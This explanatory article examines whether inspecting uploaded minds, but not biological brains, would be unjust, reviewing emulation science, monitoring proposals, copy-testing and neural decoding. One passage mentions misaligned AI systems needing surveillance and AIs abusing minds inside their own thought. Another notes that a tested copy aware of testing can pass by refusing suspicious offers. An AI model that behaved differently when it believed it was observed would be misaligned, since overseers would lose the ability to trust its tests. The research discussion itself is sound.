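# Unequal surveillance of uploaded minds and biological humans

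## What is an uploaded mind, and why would anyone inspect one?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would copy a person's mind from a living brain into a computer. It would rely on whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the causal structure of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. An uploaded mind, or upload, is a person who exists as such an emulation. The wider term "digital person" covers anyone whose mind runs on a computer, including minds created there that never had a biological brain.

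Nobody has yet uploaded a human mind to a computer. If uploaded people ever exist, their minds will be open to examination in a way that no biological human's has been. Whoever controls a computer can pause a program, copy everything it holds in memory and examine the copy, whereas an outside observer can learn little from a living brain. A government worried about crime or abuse could therefore inspect the internal states of digital people's minds and leave biological people's minds alone because it has no means of reading them. Few authors have directly addressed whether that would be unjust or what fair treatment would look like. Most of the relevant arguments come from work on the ethics of brain emulation, theories of equality, surveillance law, and technology for reading activity from living brains.

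### Scan, model, run

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises it as three problems: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a working model, and building computers that can run it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the two separate jobs involved in scanning an animal's brain. While the animal is alive, researchers record its neurons' activity with electrodes or with microscopes that detect fluorescent signals. After its death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome,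 a wiring diagram of the neurons and the synapses where they pass signals to one another.

Modelling turns the diagram into equations. In a simple model, each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Each synapse gets a strength and, in better models, a rule for how that strength changes with use, which would let the model learn. Researchers tune these values until the model's activity matches their recordings. Where they have no recordings, they must infer the values from anatomy, which leaves much undetermined. A computer then runs the model by stepping through the equations moment by moment, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

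Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs by whatever means work, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. The distinction matters for inspection because an official searching the diary model would find the diary and some plausible invention, while one searching the emulation would be searching the diarist's memories.

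As of October 2026, researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a few very small animals and only fragments for larger ones. In September an international team published the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the best sample is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses from that sample and matched them to recorded activity from about 75,000 neurons. Researchers have made less progress on running brains than on mapping them. The startup Eon Systems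 claimed in March 2026 to have connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body, but it had not released the new part of the work, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The model's synapses also never change, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, according to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*. After many videos in September showed virtual flies playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades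 away.

### The assumption that uploads are people

Unequal inspection can wrong an upload only if it is a person. The working assumption is that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious and a person. The most serious doubt comes from philosophers who hold that consciousness is essentially biological. On their view, an upload might talk, joke and plead exactly as the original human did while having no experiences.

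In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers sets out the dispute over whether an uploaded mind could be conscious and argues that it could. He concedes that nobody has any idea how silicon could give rise to consciousness, but replies that nobody has any idea how neurons do it either. He then imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared during the process, it would have to either vanish suddenly when one tiny component was replaced or fade gradually while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would probably last to the end.

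This argument is good but falls short of proof. Chalmers assumes that a computer can reproduce the behaviour of every relevant brain component, which neuroscientists have yet to establish. A committed biological theorist can also accept the strange consequence and say that a person could lose her inner life without noticing, since noticing is one of the things she would lose. Chalmers points out that no "consciousness meter" exists to settle the matter, so a government would have to choose its policy towards uploads without knowing whether they were conscious.

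Chalmers has no settled view on whether an upload would be the same person as the original. The upload's claim to privacy does not depend on the answer, because she would be a person either way.

### The published case for monitoring

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argue for monitoring computers that house minds in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). Their central claim is that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. They offer their propositions "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse them officially.

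One reason to inspect uploaded minds is to detect hidden cruelty. The owner of a computer could create a mind, imprison it, torment it, copy it against its will or kill it without anyone else knowing. Bostrom and Shulman compare such inspection to the services that protect children from abuse at home.

Another reason to inspect uploads is theft. An upload and her copies might earn their living from a valuable skill they share, and someone could copy her files and put the stolen version to work. Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy of minds "can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". They add that much of a state's wealth might consist of such minds, so a single act of piracy could harm the whole country.

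Bostrom and Shulman also worry about minds that are dangerous in themselves. AI systems that are misaligned (their goals conflict with those of the people they are supposed to serve) or have criminal intentions might need close surveillance during some phases of the transition to advanced machine intelligence. Since an AI might be able to create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them there, Bostrom and Shulman think regulators may even have to monitor harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thought. Finally, if most people and most business move into computers, ordinary law on wages, workplace safety or drugs will have to apply there too.

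These reasons support different kinds of monitoring. The arguments from cruelty and theft treat the digital person as a possible victim and whoever controls the machine as the suspect. An inspector looking for a prisoner might need to know only which programs were running and whether the people in them could speak freely to the outside world. Only the argument from dangerous minds gives a reason to examine the digital person's own thoughts, and Bostrom and Shulman make it about AI systems with bad or alien goals. Extending it to uploads requires further argument, because an upload starts out with the motives of the human she was made from. The worry about beings abused inside a mind applies even less well to uploads, because an upload's imagination could no more create a conscious victim than a biological novelist's could, unless she had gained new mental powers.

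Bostrom and Shulman do not propose an underclass, and the same document includes a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which gives equal moral status to beings who differ only in the physical material their minds run on. They also suggest that, to limit the intrusion, a digital inspector with full access to the machine could report whether a crime was under way and then discard its memory of everything else. Even so, a power to look inside any hardware that can house a mind exposes the minds of all uploads but not those of biological humans.

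### Five levels of access

"Monitoring" can mean anything from reading an electricity bill to reading a mind, so it helps to separate five levels of access that officials might have to a digital person.

1. Account and resource records. Officials learn who pays for the hardware, how much memory and processing time a mind uses, when it runs and how many copies exist.
2. Boundary monitoring. Officials watch what the person sends, receives, buys and uses, including any commands she gives to machines in the physical world.
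3. A snapshot of the mind's state. Officials obtain a complete copy of the data that make up the mind at one moment, as numbers that nobody has yet interpreted.
4. Decoded content. Officials translate those numbers into something that they can understand, such as words, images, memories, intentions or moods.
5. Experiments on a copy. Officials start a second running mind from a snapshot, place it in a situation of their choosing and observe what it does.

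Account records and boundary monitoring stay outside the mind, while inspecting the mind itself begins with a snapshot. Taking one might be technically easy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a whole mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. At the same rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need roughly 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, about a thousand times as much. This is probably a minimum, because nobody knows how much molecular detail a faithful emulation requires. How much of this data an inspector could understand is a separate and difficult question.

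Handing over a snapshot of an uploaded mind is dangerous even if nobody has interpreted it, because anyone with the right hardware could run it. Officials who could not decode any of it could still experiment on a copy. They could offer the copy a bribe, or let it believe that nobody was watching, and learn from its behavior what the original would probably do. If uploads are conscious, the copy experiences all of this. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, so on their view a hundred trials with a frightened copy would mean a hundred episodes of fear. They also warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in every other copy of the same mind.

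Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that infers someone's inner thoughts and personality from readily observable public behaviour. With such a tool, boundary monitoring would begin to reveal information that otherwise requires decoding the mind itself.

Officials can already inspect biological people at the outer levels, through bank records and wiretaps. They have no equivalent of the snapshot, so they cannot experiment on a copy. The methods that map a brain synapse by synapse destroy it, and researchers have not yet recorded more than nine-tenths of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with about 300. Only decoding has a partial counterpart in living brains.

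### Mara and her upload

Suppose Mara is a virologist who knows how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. A clinic scans her brain without harming it and starts an emulation. Chalmers says no technology for non-destructive uploading is on the horizon, but supposing it exists gives a clean comparison. The next day there are two virologists with the same memories, character and expertise. One has a body and a laboratory bench, while the other runs on a server and could rent time in an automated laboratory.

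Their government has a substrate-based rule, which means it decides whom to inspect by what the mind runs on. Every month, the company that hosts the upload must give officials a snapshot of her mind. They decode it and search for any plan to build a weapon. If they find something that worries them, they may run a copy and question it. Officials can monitor Mara only as they can other biological citizens, by reading her account records and, with a judge's warrant, tapping her communications.

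Now suppose the institute where Mara made her career shuts down her research programme. Both women are furious, and for one evening both think about what they could do with the virus in the freezer. Neither writes anything down or tells anyone. Officials will read about the upload's thoughts at the end of the month, but they will never learn about Mara's.

Chalmers uses a similar pair, BioDave and DigiDave, to ask which of them is Dave. He finds it natural to say that DigiDave has some rights but lacks BioDave's claim to Dave's possessions and friends. Unlike a house, privacy of thought could belong in full to both Maras without either losing anything, so the fact that Mara was there first does not explain why only she should keep it.

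The rule also exposes Mara to some surveillance, because the upload shares her memories from before the scan. Officials who decode those memories will learn about her marriage, her quarrels and whatever her friends had told her in confidence, although the law forbids them to inspect her brain.

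## How much could an inspector learn from an uploaded mind?

The officials who receive a monthly snapshot of the upload's mind have complete access to it, but they may not know how to interpret it. For example, they may not know that one group of numbers holds the memory of a wedding and another holds a plan to steal a virus. Experience with simpler systems suggests that complete access to a system is not enough to interpret it.

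An inspector's access to an uploaded mind would have no gaps. The model runs in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene (2025) explain in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that its state is typically well defined only before and after each step. An observer would miss nothing between steps, and officials could record the state after any step and rerun the mind from there.

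### What a complete record would take

In their 2008 Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much data an emulation would need at most of eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. A middle level tracks individual neurons and the connections between them. With 100 billion neurons, a million billion connections and eight bytes per connection, one snapshot takes 8,000 terabytes, a few times more than the minimum implied by the mouse figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. A more detailed level divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, tracks ten variables in each and needs 10,000 terabytes. If a faithful emulation also had to track proteins, it would need 10 million terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom describe these as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

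To keep a continuous record, officials would have to save the whole state after every jump. The roadmap assumes 1,000 jumps per second for the simpler model and 10,000 for the more detailed one. The first two rows of the table multiply these rates by the size of a snapshot. The third row uses a much smaller estimate by Freitas, cited in the roadmap, that counts only the signals neurons send one another.

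| What officials keep | Data per second | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every state of the simpler model | 8 million terabytes | 690 billion terabytes |
| Every state of the more detailed model | 100 million terabytes | 8.6 trillion terabytes |
| Only the signals between neurons | 12.5 terabytes | 1.1 million terabytes |

Nobody could store the first two. Officials could instead keep one snapshot from the start of the month and a log of everything the upload saw, heard and read, then rerun any hour that interested them. This would work because a program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs, including any random numbers it uses, goes through the same steps again. They would need a computer as powerful as the one that hosts her, which the roadmap puts at about a billion billion operations per second for the simpler model. If uploads are conscious, rerunning an hour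 also raises a moral problem, because somebody would have to live through it again so that officials could look at it.

Very little of this data is what officials want. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite a 1986 estimate by Landauer, who concluded from memory experiments that people learn about two bits per second while awake, or about 1.5 billion bits in all. That is less than 200 megabytes, while a snapshot of the simpler model takes up 8,000 terabytes, about 40 million times as much. If Landauer was roughly right, officials would be searching for a small amount of memory scattered through all those connection strengths.

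### The microprocessor experiment

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether complete data about a system lead to understanding it. The study used a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor, which powered early computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had stripped the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, the switches that do the computing. A simulator built from this map could track every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as if it were an animal with three behaviours, the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

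"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip to see whether each of three video games would still load, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. The remaining few hundred mattered for some games and not others, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and have no special connection with any game.

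Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel on the screen had a particular brightness. In a brain, this would suggest that the cells' job was to respond to light, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The average activity of whole areas of the chip showed rhythms that resembled brain waves, but these were side effects of the computation. A statistical technique for tracing which parts of the chip influenced which found some real connections and some false ones.

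They had the most success when they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Even so, they learned much less about how the chip works than an electrical engineering student does. The article *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result "sobering".

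An inspector could make the same mistakes with an upload. He might switch off her neurons one at a time, find that she could not think about the virus without some of them, and wrongly conclude that those neurons stored her plans for it.

Jonas and Kording accept that people should be wary of generalising between processors and brains. They recorded the chip only while it was loading games, and they say tasks designed to isolate one kind of computation would have made their results easier to interpret. But most of the differences they list between the chip and a brain make the chip easier to study. The chip is tiny, behaves the same way every time, and has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

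### The roundworm

Biologists have had a real nervous system to practise on for much longer. In 1986 they published a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, but it was still far more complete than the map of any other animal.

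Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring map predicts what its neurons do. In 113 worms, they used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head. They then ran the same experiment on a computer model built from the wiring map. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average response, the model scored below zero. When they adjusted the strength and sign of the model's connections to fit their measurements, the match improved but remained poor.

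A wiring map's predictions are inaccurate partly because the map often doesn't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, and omits the chemicals that neurons release to reach cells they aren't connected to. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release many of these chemicals, the predictions improved.

The worm is therefore a weaker warning about uploads than the microprocessor. An emulation's files would have to include the strength and sign of every connection, and any drifting chemicals that affect behaviour, or the upload would not act like Mara. More complete data help, since the responses Randi and colleagues measured predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than models based on anatomy did.

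Researchers have since made progress by starting from recordings of neural activity. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons that receive signals from more than 100 others. Once fitted to recordings, the model reproduced the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing. In *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026), researchers predicted a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons, but they found it hard to learn a model of the whole nervous system because each experiment records only some of the cells. Forty years after the first map, scientists can predict how a worm will crawl from recordings of its neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues still list working out function directly from structure as an unsolved problem.

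### Recognising a thought without understanding the mind

Artificial neural networks may be the closest existing comparison with uploads, because their developers can read, copy and rerun everything inside them. Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that researchers had made progress in explaining networks that classify images, but that more complex systems remained "completely opaque". Researchers have since matched some patterns of activity inside language models, the networks behind chatbots, to particular topics or concepts. They can still explain only part of what such a model does, even with full access to it.

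An inspector may not need a full explanation, however. Jonas and Kording could spot the chip's clock signal without understanding the chip because they already knew what the signal looked like. Officials could likewise collect known examples by showing a copy of the upload thousands of pictures, or asking her to recall thousands of events, and then train software to recognise the patterns that went with each. The software might then detect that she was thinking about the virus, even if nobody knew how her brain produced the thought. It would probably work on her copies too, at least until their experiences made them very different from her. It might work badly on anyone else, because human brains do not share a neuron-by-neuron layout the way roundworm brains largely do.

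An uploaded virologist thinks about viruses all day. Officials would need to distinguish a plan to release one from a fear, a daydream or the plot of a thriller she was reading. To train software to recognise a real plan, they would need examples of her planning an attack, which don't exist if she is innocent. They could get some only by putting copies of her into situations that might lead the copies to plan an attack.

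### Testing a copy

An inspector could learn about an uploaded mind by staging tests, without decoding its contents. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an organisation could find emulated workers it trusts by running copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and "staged situations" until it had a clear picture of their loyalties. He also imagines an international monitoring team that would test every citizen in the world for violations of a treaty on dangerous technology. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares such repeated testing to the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. She adds that moral objections might prevent it.

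Suppose officials have a snapshot of Mara's upload from the week after the institute closed her research programme. They start a copy in a simulation of her usual surroundings, with no connection to the outside world. She believes it is an ordinary Tuesday. A message arrives from a former colleague who is also furious, offering her unsupervised time in an automated laboratory. The officials watch to see whether she reports him, ignores him or starts sending instructions to the laboratory. Then they delete her, start another copy from the same snapshot and change one detail, such as the amount of money on offer or the risk of getting caught. After 200 runs, 194 copies refused and six accepted.

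Each run shows how an exact copy of the upload, as it was at the snapshot, behaved in the tested situation. Officials can repeat the test without the subject remembering the last attempt, and they can learn more this way than any psychologist could about a biological person. They would even learn something about Mara, whose own brain they may not inspect, although less and less as her life diverged from the upload's.

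However, the number of acceptances depends mainly on which offers officials chose to make, so six acceptances out of 200 do not mean that the upload has a 3 percent chance of committing a crime. Two copies that start from the same state and receive the same inputs do the same thing, unless the emulation includes random noise that differs between runs. With enough computing power, officials could search millions of offers for one that worked, and most people would probably accept something. An acceptance would show that the upload could be tempted, not that she had a plan.

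A clean record would also prove little. The upload knows about the government's rule, so every copy of her knows that it may be in a test. A patient criminal would refuse every suspicious offer, just as an innocent person would. Officials could remove the copy's memory of the rule, but then they would be testing someone slightly different from the upload.

The results would also go out of date. Shulman notes that a copy's values may change with new experiences, and he suggests that organisations could prevent this by employing people who agree to be deleted after a short time. Mara's upload has not agreed to this, and by the time officials finish testing a month-old snapshot of her, she may have calmed down and found another job, or become angrier.

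Officials might also be tempted to save money by running their 200 copies with longer jumps than the upload's own host uses. Linssen and Koene point out that halving the length of each jump typically doubles the amount of computing, but that numerical accuracy can have a large effect on how a simulated network behaves, so the copies might behave differently from her. They also warn that if software misses some synapses when it reconstructs a brain from a scan, the errors could erase or distort memories, so what the upload remembers about Mara's friends might be false.

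Even a very accurate test, including software that decodes thoughts, would mostly flag innocent people if few uploads were dangerous. If 100 out of ten million uploads would build a weapon, a test that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones.

### Everyone else with access

People other than officials could also look inside an uploaded mind. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, observed that "anybody with access to the system" running an emulation could erase her or change her mental states. She might have no control over the hardware that keeps her alive, and somebody could copy her without her ever finding out. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, builds on this passage to argue that emulations with adult minds could be as dependent on others as very small children, possibly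 for their whole lives.

Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. When more people can independently provide what someone needs, each of them has less power over her. An upload who can choose among twenty hosting companies is therefore safer from a cruel one. But each additional organisation that holds her snapshot is another place from which it can leak. If a government demands monthly copies, they could leak from the government or from any contractor who maintains its machines.

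The evidence officials collect is also weaker because uploaded minds can be edited. If officials find a plan to build a weapon in an upload's snapshot, she may have made it, or someone at the hosting company may have written it into her files. Just as a biological suspect can say that the police planted a gun in her house, an upload could say that someone planted the intention in her mind, even if she sincerely remembered forming it.

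Stolen snapshots are a greater danger. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing power from theft, but is more likely to destabilise international politics if thieves can take it easily. They tentatively suggest that computers can be made secure enough.

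Suppose a government that inspects uploads archives a complete copy of Mara's upload every month, including everything she knows about the virus. A thief who broke into the archive could run a copy and keep restarting her, trying different threats and offers until she revealed what she knew.

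## How much can be read from a biological brain?

No copy of the biological Mara's mind exists for a thief to steal. To learn what she was thinking, officials would have to record her brain activity and infer her thoughts from it, which is called neural decoding. The best recordings come from electrodes implanted in the brain, but a government could hardly operate on everyone, so officials would have to record people without implants from outside the skull.

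### Scanners, helmets and caps

Researchers mainly use three methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which increases where neurons are working harder. The blood responds several seconds late, so an fMRI recording blurs together many words of ordinary speech. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce when they fire, and electroencephalography (EEG) uses scalp sensors to detect their electrical signals. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but the skull weakens and blurs the electrical signals far more than the magnetic ones, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*.

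| Method | What it records | Equipment | Recordings from each person in recent experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood flow | A scanner that the person lies inside | 16 hours (heard stories) |
| MEG | Magnetic fields | A helmet-shaped scanner with about 300 sensors | 1 to 10 hours (typing), about 80 hours (heard speech) |
| EEG | Electrical signals | A cap with 19 to 64 sensors | 1 hour (typing), 49 hours (silent reading) |

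Of the three, only EEG would be easy to use at an airport or a workplace, and it gives the poorest signal. MEG equipment is bulky, expensive and still confined to research laboratories, according to Clubic's *Meta progresse dans la lecture des pensées sans chirurgie du cerveau*. Smaller devices may change this. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) is portable and uses light to measure the same changes in blood flow as fMRI, though its resolution is lower, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds*. Engineers are also developing MEG sensors that work at room temperature and could fit into a wearable device.

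### Decoding a story from blood flow

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turns fMRI recordings into continuous text. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the work, describes the method in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner. The team trained a separate decoder for each person to match patterns in the recordings to the meanings of words and phrases. The participants then listened to new stories. When one of them heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". According to the university, the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time.

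The team also asked participants to imagine telling one of five short stories, and could identify the story from the decoder's output. This part of the experiment comes closest to reading a private thought, but picking out one of five known stories is much easier than transcribing an unknown one. When participants watched silent films, the decoder described some of the events on the screen. A later fMRI study, *Mind captioning* (2025), goes further and generates written descriptions of what people see or recall.

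Participants could stop the Texas decoder from reproducing a story they were hearing by naming and imagining animals, or by silently telling themselves a different story. The decoder also produced gibberish for anyone who had not helped to train it. These results offer limited reassurance because they come from only three people, all members of the laboratory, and apply to the software of 2023. Officials could keep the recordings and analyse them again years later with better software.

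People who have never trained a decoder are already less protected than they were. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (2026) describes studies in which researchers trained a decoder on some people's responses to stories, then transferred it to others by comparing how everyone's brain responded to the same silent films. A new person therefore no longer has to listen to 16 hours of stories. She still has to lie in the scanner and watch the films, so she could resist by closing her eyes.

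### Decoding typed sentences

Meta has concentrated on typing. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Brain2Qwerty and tested it on 35 healthy volunteers, who each spent about an hour typing while wearing an EEG cap or sitting in an MEG scanner. Five did both. They read a short Spanish sentence, waited a moment and typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. The software predicted each key from half a second of brain activity around the key press, then corrected the result using a statistical model of Spanish.

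The researchers measured the share of characters they would have to change, add or delete to recover the right sentence. With MEG, this averaged 32 percent, ranging from 19 percent for the best participant to 45 percent for the worst. With EEG, it averaged 67 percent, which rarely left comprehensible text. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 with averages of 29 percent for MEG and 65 percent for EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

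Brain2Qwerty mostly decodes finger movement. When it got a letter wrong, the letter it produced was usually close to the right one on the keyboard. The system also needed the exact time of each keypress. An official who had those times would probably have the keystrokes too, and could read the sentence without a brain scanner.

In June 2026, Meta announced a second version in *From Brain Waves to Words*. The new system no longer needs to know when the keys were pressed. Nine volunteers each typed for ten hours, producing about 22,000 sentences in total. The system got 39 percent of words wrong on average. For the best participant, it got 22 percent wrong and decoded 28 percent of sentences perfectly. An earlier fMRI study had a word error rate of 92 to 94 percent.

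Much of the improvement comes from a language model that turns a noisy signal into a fluent sentence even when the signal contains little information. The Decoder reports that when one participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". A paralysed patient can correct such an error, but in an investigation it could be disastrous, because a wrong sentence reads as smoothly as a right one and the suspect may have no way to show that she never thought it.

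### Words heard and words thought

*Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), separates language that people articulate, language they perceive and language they only imagine. It reports that the three involve brain systems that only partly overlap. A method that decodes typing therefore may not work for listening or for thinking in words.

Many experiments use heard speech because the researchers know exactly what the person heard and when, but the timing can mislead them. An influential method from *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) takes three seconds of recording from the start of each word and feeds all the segments from a sentence into a neural network together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) point out in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that neighbouring segments overlap, and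 that the amount of overlap shows how long each word lasted. The network could therefore learn that a very short word was probably "the" without using brain activity.

To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that had nothing to do with the speech. The method identified common words with 22.0 percent accuracy, compared with 22.3 percent on real recordings. They found that timing explains little of Brain2Qwerty's performance, so this criticism probably does not undermine Meta's results. Any police force considering buying a neural decoder should still ask to see how it performs on recordings that contain no brain activity.

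Once the shortcut was removed, the software had to use the brain recordings, and it did better. Jayalath and Parker Jones tested it on 100 short sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for help or water. The word error rate was 65.6 percent with one recording of each word and 36.6 percent with five, compared with 73.8 percent for a language model without brain data. The test conditions were favorable, though, because the vocabulary contained only 92 words, the researchers told the system when each word began, and all the recordings came from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of audio.

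In November 2026, Yang and Duan of Uploading Inc reported in *MEG2text* that their system placed the correct word among its ten best guesses about 64 percent of the time, 17 percentage points better than an earlier system. Officials who had ten guesses for each word Mara heard would still know very little about what she thought of it.

None of these experiments decoded a participant's spontaneous thoughts. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) explains that researchers cannot pair recordings of someone's spontaneous inner monologue with its words, because nobody else knows what the words were. Researchers also cannot check whether people asked to repeat a phrase silently did so. Jain used silent reading as a substitute, recording one person for about 49 hours with a 19-sensor cap while words flashed past on a screen. The decoder identified words better than chance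 and kept improving with more data, but the experimenter had chosen those words.

The inspector of an upload has a similar problem, but he can ask copies of the upload to think about chosen subjects while he records every neuron.

### Lies and guilty knowledge

Officials may not need a transcript of Mara's thoughts if a machine can tell them whether she is lying. The traditional lie detector, the polygraph, records bodily signs such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific committee, concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people untrained in beating them. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same bodily signs as lying. The committee also cited evidence that truthful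 members of stigmatised groups may respond the way examiners expect liars to.

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by recording the brain itself. Some compare fMRI recordings of people lying and telling the truth, on the theory that inventing a lie takes more mental effort. Others test for guilty knowledge by showing a suspect the murder weapon among similar objects while recording EEG. They look for the P300, an electrical response that typically follows about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful.

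Both techniques measure something that often accompanies guilt but can also occur without it. An honest person may work hard to choose her words, and a liar may need less effort if she has rehearsed her story. In the test for guilty knowledge, a suspect can make some of the harmless objects produce a response too by giving them a private meaning, for example by pressing her toe against her shoe whenever one of them appears. An innocent person may also recognise the important object, as Mara would recognise every virus in her institute's freezer.

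The committee had the same worry about the polygraph, because people can consciously alter every bodily sign it measures. It also concluded in 2003 that no alternative, including measures of brain activity, had yet outperformed the polygraph. Language decoders have improved greatly since then, but the Texas participants still defeated a modern one by thinking about animals, which requires no equipment and very little training.

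Testing for guilty knowledge also requires a crime that has already happened, with details that only the culprit and the police know. A government looking for people who may commit a crime in the future has no such details to show them.

### Searching a whole city

Screening biological people would produce many false alarms, just as screening uploads would. The National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, though it noted that the evidence doesn't justify an index that high. The examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be before an employee fails.

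| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the sensitive setting, only one in every 200 employees who fail is a spy. With the cautious setting, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee judged this choice unacceptable and the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

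Now suppose that a city of one million people contains 20 who are planning an attack, and that officials have a neural decoder that correctly flags 95 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These rates are very generous, since none of the experiments described above detected plans of any kind. The decoder would flag 19 plotters, miss one, and flag about 50,000 innocent people. Only about one in 2,600 of the people flagged would be a plotter. If clearing each suspect took one police officer one working day, the work would occupy more than 200 officers for a year. Reducing the false alarm rate to one in a thousand would still leave about 1,000 innocent suspects.

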